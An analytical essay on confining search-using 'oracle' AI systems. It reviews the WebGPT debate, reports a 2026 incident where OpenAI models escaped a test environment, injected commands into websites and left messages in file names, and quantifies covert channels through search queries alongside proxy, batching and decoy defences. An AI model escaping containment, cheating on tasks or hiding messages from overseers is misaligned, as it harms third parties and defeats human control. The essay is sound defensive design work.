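In 2021, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues) trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web, such as how to get the neighbourhood crows to bring gifts. The model typed commands to search Bing, click on a link, scroll, quote a passage, or stop and write its answer. The best version produced 64 answers to each question and kept the one that a model of human preferences ranked highest. People preferred its answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time.

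Because of those 64 attempts, limiting the answer does even less to limit what the system does. Each attempt allowed up to 100 actions, so one question could lead to 6,400 commands, though many of them only moved around a page. The operator discarded 63 of the answers but could not undo the searches that produced them.

Nakano and colleagues wrote that a model able to fill in web forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer, and that reinforcement learning would probably strengthen this behavior if the model ever stumbled on it. They considered the risk from WebGPT very low because it could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links, and was far too weak to get around those limits. They cited a science-fiction novel for the idea that a stronger system might. They added that the burden of proving safety should rise with capability, even during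 training, and suggested tripwire tests to catch a model exploiting such openings early. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that searches and links "can have side-effects".

The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that following a link means sending a GET or HEAD request (HEAD asks for information about a page without the page itself), and that these requests are supposed to be harmless but on many websites are not. Browsers cut back on fetching links in advance partly because too many users had accidentally logged themselves out, deleted files or banned people this way.

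A model that can only follow links can still follow one that deletes something. But WebGPT's limit was tighter than the GET-only rule that failed on the German wiki in 2026, because WebGPT couldn't write its own URLs and so couldn't have put new text into an edit.

### The dispute over keeping models offline

Hilton (2022), in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, responded to the worry that such research lets AI "out of the box". He argued that more capable systems need less access to cause harm, so only heavy restrictions help much, and these hinder research in ways that are hard to justify. He also thought that early experiments would reveal problems while the stakes were low and help institutions learn to deal with them. However, he suggested thinking carefully before training models on tasks that require real side effects.

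In symbols, let a(c) be the least access with which a system of capability c could do serious harm. It falls as c rises. A restriction that leaves the system with access r protects people only while

r < a(c).

Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, rejected this reasoning in an exchange there later in 2022. He thought that if a capable model can do great harm with very little access, that is a reason to restrict access more. He also doubted that there was a sharp threshold. Even a partial restriction makes it harder for a system to build up a detailed picture of the outside world or to learn habits of manipulating people.

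Habryka objected to the direction of the research, which he described as roughly reinforcement learning on the internet, though he didn't think GPT-3 with a browser was dangerous. Such training rewards a system for acting on its own where its actions leave permanent traces and are hard to supervise. Direct access to the internet would also make it almost impossible to stop a system from carrying memories from one run to the next. His description fits only part of the project. Nakano and colleagues trained some versions by reinforcement learning on the live web, but left them out of the main evaluations because this training added little when they were already picking the best of many answers.

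In the exchange, Hilton mainly explained that he had wanted to study truthfulness and human oversight. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, wrote the long defence of WebGPT. He wasn't neutral, since the paper thanks him and Beth Barnes for suggesting the project, and he had told the team early on that he thought the risks were insignificant.

Christiano argued that the danger comes mostly from how intelligent a model is, so developers would do better to use a weaker model with more freedom to act than a smarter one behind a barrier. In his view, a model smart enough to do harm with web access could very likely do harm without it, and a company that relies on its barrier risks catastrophe from a single leak. He expected that if a successor to WebGPT gamed its rewards, the field would learn a lot from the example with essentially no direct harm.

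Both men were mostly comparing the live web with no web at all. A frozen snapshot weakens Christiano's case, because in the published comparisons it lowers a finished agent's accuracy by at most about 8 percentage points, and sometimes not at all. An operator therefore has much less reason to prefer a freer model. WebGPT might have managed well with a snapshot, since almost all its training questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, which tend not to go out of date quickly.

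### When the answer is the only effect

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an oracle would be unsafe even if its restrictions worked perfectly, in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an AI that may talk to only one person, Alice, through whom people hope to obtain miraculous new technology. Alice will have to carry out many steps that she doesn't understand, so the AI can in effect act in the world through her, without needing to trick her. They argue that an AI that can't affect the world is useless, and that people who let it affect the world in order to use it give up the safety of confinement.

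That argument is convincing for inventions that nobody can check, but much less so for small questions. If Alice asks which of 1,024 companies will grow fastest, she gets a name and understands what she is about to do with it. The oracle can steer her only by choosing a different name. Answers become less safe as they carry more information, but a small amount of useful information doesn't remove all safety.

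This objection applies to any oracle that gives answers, including one that never searches. Searching can add to the danger, though, because research can make an answer more powerful. An oracle that has read someone's interviews will be better at persuading that person, even if it read them in a frozen copy and leaked nothing. With free-text answers, a searching oracle can therefore be more dangerous than one that never searched, however good the restrictions are. The low-bandwidth design contains most of this extra danger, because reading can only change which item the oracle picks from the list. The counterfactual design removes the reward for persuading anyone.

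### Restrictions that fail

Restrictions can fail because the people who build them overlook flaws. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI explains that its models escaped their isolated test environment in July 2026 through a previously unknown flaw in an internal package server. The server supplied the models with packages, much as a search tool supplies an oracle with pages.

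OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for these tests, and the tasks were about hacking. An oracle answering questions about pension debts would have less reason to look for flaws. But the two oracle designs assume an arbitrarily capable oracle, which would still look for them, and the argument has to hold for that oracle.

A restriction on a live connection has more ways to fail, because it depends on other people's websites too. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that by 25 September OpenAI had warned dozens of organisations about what its models had done in training and evaluations. In some cases the models entered instructions into websites through query or command injection, which makes a site run text that it should have treated as data. The sites included some run by governments and universities, partly because research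 tasks often direct models to authoritative sources. A list of trusted websites would probably have included many of them.

How much of the extra effects remains therefore depends on the restriction. A paraphrasing proxy leaves a live connection to the internet, and the proxy has to handle every query correctly. An oracle that searches a frozen snapshot, on machines with no route to the internet, has the same equipment as an oracle without a search tool, except for the machine that stores the pages.

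### Planning inside a library

Choosing what to read in order to answer a question is a form of planning. Suppose eight authors fit the clues in a question. One query would divide them into two groups of four, and another would separate one author from the other seven. If all eight are equally likely, the even split always leaves 4 candidates. The uneven split leaves an average of

(1/8) × 1 + (7/8) × 7 = 6.25.

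A good searcher predicts the results of its own actions and compares them to choose the even split, whether the pages come from the live web or a hard drive. Researchers have trained systems for both by the same method. Nakano and colleagues cite work from 2019 that used reinforcement learning to teach systems to search and scroll through a single document, and that proposed the whole web as a next step.

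Practice at planning may build habits that matter later, if someone connects the system to the internet or it finds a flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the break-in to models that resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Its technical report adds that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, attempted to cheat 12.6% of the time. In at least half of those attempts, it had noticed the rule it was breaking. A system could learn the same persistence by answering hard questions about a fixed offline corpus.

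The natural reply is that an oracle searching a fixed library has nothing for its plans to act on. Its queries change only what the oracle knows, not the library or anything outside it. A chess program also plans many moves ahead, and nobody needs to confine it, because its plans concern only the pieces on a board.

This reply is right about the queries, but the plan ends with an answer, and the people who read or score it are outside the library. WebGPT had to support its answers with quoted passages so that people could judge them more easily. This gave it an incentive to choose passages that the judges would find convincing, even if they didn't fairly represent the evidence. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this in how the model accepted a question's assumptions, and they expected more capable models to do it more.

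A frozen copy doesn't prevent such cherry-picking, and a large one probably contains support for almost any claim. On one test question, WebGPT drew on an unreliable source and answered that people can make a wish come true by the power of thought. Nakano and colleagues suggest having models debate, with one looking for evidence against another's findings. For an oracle, limits on the answer address the problem more directly. If it can only pick from a list and shows no quotations, its research can influence people only through that pick. Rewarding it only for answers that nobody reads also removes the reward for research aimed at impressing readers.

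A system that searches only a frozen snapshot can therefore remain an oracle, and be roughly as safe as one that never searched, provided its answers follow one of the two designs. A system with a live connection has a second output, even if a proxy makes it very narrow, and calling the system an oracle hides that output, which needs the most watching.

### How the predictions of 2021 and 2022 turned out

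The warning that a model might edit Wikipedia to fake a source was nearly right. Agents learned to edit wikis, but they did it to share answers. This doesn't prove Nakano and colleagues wrong, because their reassurance was only about WebGPT. Gwern was right that a GET request can do far more than waste bandwidth.

Events in 2026 also supported Habryka's prediction about memory, as agents left notes and files on the web for later runs to find. His fear about training has some support too. Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI's timeline of the Hugging Face case begins with a training run on 7 May. He suggests that developers add much of a model's restraint late in training, and that with thousands of tasks running in parallel, staff could easily miss a few agents leaving messages in file names. But he says he knows little about how such training works in practice, and OpenAI says the break-in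 itself happened during an evaluation.

Christiano's doubts about barriers seem more justified after July 2026, when models that could break into another company also proved able to escape their isolated environment. Hilton had doubted there would be a period when AI could do serious damage but couldn't yet escape such environments. If there was such a period, it may already be over for the strongest models, although one escape from a test with reduced safeguards isn't enough to establish that.

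The hope of learning from early failures without much harm has held up less well. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes the breach as serious but its immediate consequences as limited, which fits the idea that problems would surface before the stakes became extreme. But other people bore the consequences of these failures. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible, and a volunteer spent weeks cleaning up a wiki. Christiano was talking about a direct successor to WebGPT, so he may have expected the lessons to come from much weaker models. A bigger problem for his view is that Gwern publicly described the weakness of GET requests in 2021, and OpenAI still relied on a GET-only rule in 2026.

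### Restrictions that cost too much

A restriction protects nobody if developers drop it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to, because an AI that can read email and browse the web makes more money. If one company did constrain its AI tightly, they argue, control of the future would go to an AI from a more reckless one. WebGPT's history fits this picture. Facebook's researchers had published a language model with access to a search engine about six months earlier, so OpenAI couldn't have kept the whole field offline by holding back. (The Facebook system was more limited. It wrote a query and received documents, but it couldn't click on links.)

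Competition is only part of the problem, because a company also bears only part of the harm it causes. Let g be what it gains each year by dropping the restriction, p the yearly chance of an accident that the restriction would have prevented, D the total damage and s the share of the damage that the company pays for. A company that cares only about money keeps the restriction while

g < p × s × D.

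Suppose live search earns a company $10 million a year more than a frozen copy but brings a 1% chance of an accident costing $2 billion, of which the company would pay a tenth. The company's expected loss is $2 million, so it switches to live search. But the total expected loss is $20 million, so the switch does more harm than good. Laws that make developers pay for more of the damage would raise the company's expected loss, and better frozen copies would reduce its gain from live search.

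Companies do sometimes make large sacrifices for safety. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI took a misaligned internal model offline for months while it developed new safeguards. He objects that this didn't address why the model misbehaved, and the same model or a similar one later broke into Hugging Face. PerspectivesMed's *IA : Inquiétante « autonomie » des modèles d'Open AI* reports that OpenAI tightened the security of its test environments after the break-in, even though that may slow its work. But both measures came after something had already gone wrong, and they concerned research systems, not products that customers could abandon for a rival's.

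OpenAI's products fit the argument that restrictions are more likely to survive competition when they take little away from users. Codex searches stored pages by default, presumably because programmers lose little by it, while Lockdown Mode, which takes much more away from users, is optional. By the same logic, a frozen copy of the web for historical questions has a good chance of surviving, but a form that allows only 1,024 possible queries is very unlikely to survive in open-ended research.

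## Combining the measures

No single measure closes every route out of a search tool, so an operator will usually need several. Some work better together, but others conflict, because hiding queries from outsiders can also hide them from the people who need to check them.

Apple's photo search combines measures that depend on each other. According to Apple, an iPhone identifies a landmark in a photo by searching an index on the company's servers. The phone encrypts its description of the landmark, but an encrypted search of the whole index would take too much computing, so the phone names the section it needs. The choice of section alone could reveal what the photo shows, so the phone also requests other sections as decoys, and a relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address. Asi, Boemer and colleagues (2024), who describe the underlying search system in *Wally*, point out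 that the relay wouldn't be enough without the decoys, because the server would still see which sections people ask for. The system needs only one or two decoys per real query on average, because many people search at once and their decoys protect each other.

### The order of the steps

A proxy between an oracle and the live web has to apply the measures in a particular order:

1. Record the oracle's request exactly as written.
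2. Rewrite the request or turn it into a form.
3. Check it against the cap and against what earlier queries have revealed.
4. Fill any empty places in the batch with dummy queries.
5. Sort the batch.
6. Encrypt the queries, if the server supports PIR, and send them at a set time.

Rewriting has to come before batching because the proxy may refuse a query, which would leave a gap in a finished batch. Rewriting also takes longer for some queries than for others, so if the proxy did it after the scheduled release, the delays would reopen the timing channel.

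Auditing has to come before encryption. With PIR, the server's log would contain 20 unreadable requests, so only the trusted client's log would be useful.

An outside auditor may not want to rely on the operator's log. In *Zero-Knowledge Middleboxes*, Grubbs, Arun and colleagues propose that the client send a proof that its encrypted traffic follows the rules, without revealing anything else about the traffic. Zhang, DeStefano and colleagues call this earlier work impractically slow and describe their own system, Zombie, as nearly practical. Such a proof could confirm that a query is on an approved list, but not that the oracle chose it innocently. The proofs also contain random numbers that could carry a message, so the trusted client should generate the proofs too.

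### Measures that conflict

Mixing an oracle's queries with other users' makes auditing harder. Under *Oblivious HTTP*, an internet standard from the IETF, a relay can see who sent a request but can't read it, and the server can read the request but can't see who sent it. Neither can tell that one oracle has sent 20 queries that together reveal a secret. According to the standard, only someone who can read the requests can detect some kinds of abuse. If the relay then slows or blocks one client because the server reported abuse, the server may learn who sent what. An operator can avoid this by counting and logging queries before they reach the relay.

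Mixing also works poorly with step-by-step research. According to the standard, a client that uses one reply to write the next request may let the server link the two. If a search for the performer of *Darlings* comes just before a search for Kevin Drew's band, the server can guess that one client sent both. Each extra round also weakens the protection that decoys give. At the privacy setting that Asi and colleagues use, one batch can raise an observer's confidence in a yes-or-no guess from 50% to at most about 52.5%, except for a tiny chance that the guarantee fails. Over 20 batches, the guaranteed limit rises to 88%.

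Outsiders see no queries when the oracle searches a frozen snapshot, so paraphrasing is unnecessary against them. The operator's own staff may still read up to 2,265 bits in the log. The operator can paraphrase only the copy that staff read and search the index with the oracle's original words, so that paraphrasing does not reduce search quality. Adding PIR to a snapshot is wasteful because there is no outside server to hide the searches from.

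### A question about the past

Suppose someone asks which of 1,024 companies grew fastest in 2020. A broad crawl should contain the companies' annual accounts, so the oracle can work entirely from a snapshot. It can run any number of searches, on machines with no route to the internet. A program reads the log and gives the staff one yes-or-no verdict. The operator releases every answer at a set time.

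Outsiders receive 0 bits from the searches, so the searches don't influence the outside world, although the answer may. Insiders receive 10 bits from the answer and 1 from the verdict, for a total of 11. If the safe limit is 10 bits, the designers can shorten the list to 512 companies, which reduces the answer to 9 bits and the total to 10.

The main drawback is incomplete coverage. If the crawl missed a small company's accounts, the oracle may pick the wrong company or have to answer "undetermined". Decoys and fixed query times would add overhead to this design without any benefit.

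### A question about this week

Now suppose the question is which of the 1,024 companies will gain most next week, and the snapshot is a month old. The oracle first researches the background offline, then chooses 20 live searches from a list of 32 topics, such as "profit warnings this week" or "strikes this week". The proxy sends them in one sorted batch, downloads all ten results for each and disconnects. The oracle continues offline with the 200 new pages.

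This completes the example with twenty queries. The table applies the measures one after another.

| Measure added | Most the queries can carry |
|---|---|
| None | 2,265 bits |
| Choose each query from 32 topics | 285 bits |
| Download all ten results every time | 218 bits |
| Send exactly 20 queries at set times | 100 bits |
| Sort the batch | 46 bits |

After sorting, observers can see only how many of the 20 queries concern each topic. To count the possibilities, picture the queries as 20 dots in a row, with 31 dividers separating the 32 topics. The row has 51 places, and 20 of them hold dots, so the number of outcomes is

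C(51,20) ≈ 7.75 × 10¹³,

and log₂ of that is about 46.1 bits.

That is 2% of the original ceiling but still 4.6 times the size of the 10-bit answer. At 8 bits per character, it holds fewer than six characters of text, so the oracle can't explain a plan or argue with anyone. It can still send its whole answer to the search provider before the person who asked receives it. If the question is about share prices, someone at the provider who knows the code could trade on the answer first.

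To get below 10 bits just by sending fewer queries, the operator would have to allow only two, which gives C(33,2) = 528 possible outcomes, or about 9 bits. Other measures reduce the number of bits while allowing more queries. Searching the same topic twice in one batch finds nothing new, so the proxy can replace repeats with other topics. With 20 different topics, C(32,20) = 225,792,840 outcomes remain, or about 28 bits.

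Better still, the proxy can send all 32 topics every time. This takes twelve extra queries and reduces the leak to 0 bits, so there is little reason to let the oracle choose from a list this short. The choice matters again with a longer list, because few operators would send 1,024 queries to hide 20.

If the oracle chooses 20 topics, it still has some influence on the world, because the searches lead to 200 page requests and it partly decides which sites receive them. It can't write its own addresses or send another batch in response to what the first reveals. If the proxy sends the full list, websites receive 320 requests, but the oracle has no influence over them. For a counterfactual oracle, the queries are then the same in every episode, so it can't use them to affect the outcome it is predicting.

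The main loss is that the oracle can't follow up on live results. If a headline reports that a supplier has gone bankrupt, the oracle can't search today's web for the supplier's customers. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Inspect, Fetch*, measured an extreme version of this loss on the 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions. With a single search, a system answered 2.2% or 6.9% correctly, depending on the search method. An agent that could keep searching and opening pages answered between 33.7% and 36.5% correctly. The oracle should lose much less than that, because it has 20 queries and can search the snapshot repeatedly before and after the batch, and last month's pages probably name most of the supplier's customers.

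### A question that needs private files

The company that plans to buy one of four rivals asks its oracle which one to choose. The answer depends on the company's private cash forecasts and on recent public news. The live queries have to come first so that the forecasts can't influence them. A program sends all 32 topics for each of the four rivals, 128 queries in total, and adds the results to the snapshot. The operator disconnects the machines before giving the oracle the private files. The oracle can then search the snapshot for anything the files suggest, in any words.

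Outsiders receive 0 bits from the files, and the person who asked receives a 2-bit answer. However, the 128 queries reveal which four companies are on the shortlist. This is harmless if everyone already knows the shortlist, but if it is secret, the queries can reveal about 35 bits, because there are more than 45 billion ways to choose four companies from 1,024. The operator can hide the shortlist by downloading news about the whole industry instead.

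The batch still puts load on other people's websites, but nothing that has read the files influences it. The log needs more protection than in the other two designs, because the oracle may quote the files in its offline searches. The operator should encrypt the log and allow only a program to read it.

The main loss is that a private fact can't prompt a live search. If the forecasts mention an obscure supplier that the snapshot doesn't cover, the oracle has to answer without information about that supplier. An operator who can't accept this could let an agent search live with the files open, and rely on privacy training and redaction.

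Those two measures combine well. In tests by Gurung and colleagues, the leakage rate with both was 1.1%, close to the 0.7% expected if their effects were independent. But the agents in those tests leaked through carelessness, not on purpose. Gurung and colleagues also didn't test whether mixing the queries with other users' would reduce leakage further.

### Going live only when necessary

When it isn't clear in advance whether a question needs the live web, the oracle can start offline, and a person can approve a live batch if the snapshot is insufficient.

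Google's Chrome browser uses a similar sequence to check for dangerous websites, though nobody has to approve its requests. Google (2024) explains that Chrome first looks in a cache on the device. If the cache has no answer, Chrome sends a shortened, scrambled form of the address through a relay to Google's servers. Google added the live check because most dangerous sites exist for less than ten minutes, while Chrome updated its local list only every 30 to 60 minutes. The relay's operator can't read the requests, but can presumably tell when a device's cache had no answer.

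Live search should require a separate permission. Giving Codex full access to the computer also turns on live search, and Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Web Search Configuration*, warns that this happens without notice, so a person can approve live search without meaning to. Amazon's web search for AI models needs two permissions, one in the request and one in the account settings. According to Amazon's documentation, one standard account policy doesn't include live access. If a developer with that policy forgets to turn live access off in the request, the model can't read stored pages either, and may answer from search results alone. Amazon also says that when a page is missing from the cache, the model may tell the user or just answer with what it has. An oracle should always report the missing page, so that people know a live search might help.

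The person who approves the search may not look closely. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved 97% of individual permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans it proposed. Some of the users who rejected a plan probably just wanted a different one. Even so, a single decision about a batch of 20 queries seems likely to get more attention than 20 separate decisions.

The request for approval is also a message from the oracle. If the oracle can give reasons in free text, the request becomes a second answer of unlimited length. A fixed notice that the snapshot was insufficient carries only 1 bit if it can appear only at a set time. If the oracle could trigger it after any of 20 offline searches, or never, the notice could carry log₂ 21 ≈ 4.4 bits. To give informed approval, the person would also have to read the chosen topics, which can carry another 46 bits. If the batch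 is always the full list of 32 topics, the person can know what they are approving without receiving those extra 46 bits.

Outsiders can learn something from whether a batch goes out at all. Evidence comes from routers, which send each request to either a cheap or an expensive AI model. Chen (2026), in *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, studied 1.7 million real requests to see what those choices reveal to someone who can't read the text. One router sent medical requests to the expensive model 31 percentage points less often than other requests of similar length. From 20 of its decisions per person, an observer could distinguish people who often asked medical questions from people who asked none, with a score of 0.71 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). These figures are rough because the AI models that labelled the medical requests failed Chen's accuracy check. But the decision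 to search the live web could reveal a question's subject in the same way, since information on some subjects goes out of date much faster than on others.

The proxy could make the decision partly random. *AVEC* (2025) analyses a system that either handles a query locally or sends it out, and limits what an observer can learn by sometimes reporting the opposite of the true decision. Suppose the proxy follows the true decision three times out of four and does the opposite otherwise. An observer who initially considers both decisions equally likely could then guess correctly at most 75% of the time. But a quarter of the questions that need a live search wouldn't get one.

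A daily download is better for a short list of topics, as it is for share prices. The proxy sends all 32 queries at the same time every day and stores the results, and a person decides only whether the oracle may read them. Outsiders can't see that decision, so even an oracle that has already opened private files can safely ask for them. This takes 320 page requests a day, many of them for pages no oracle will ever read.
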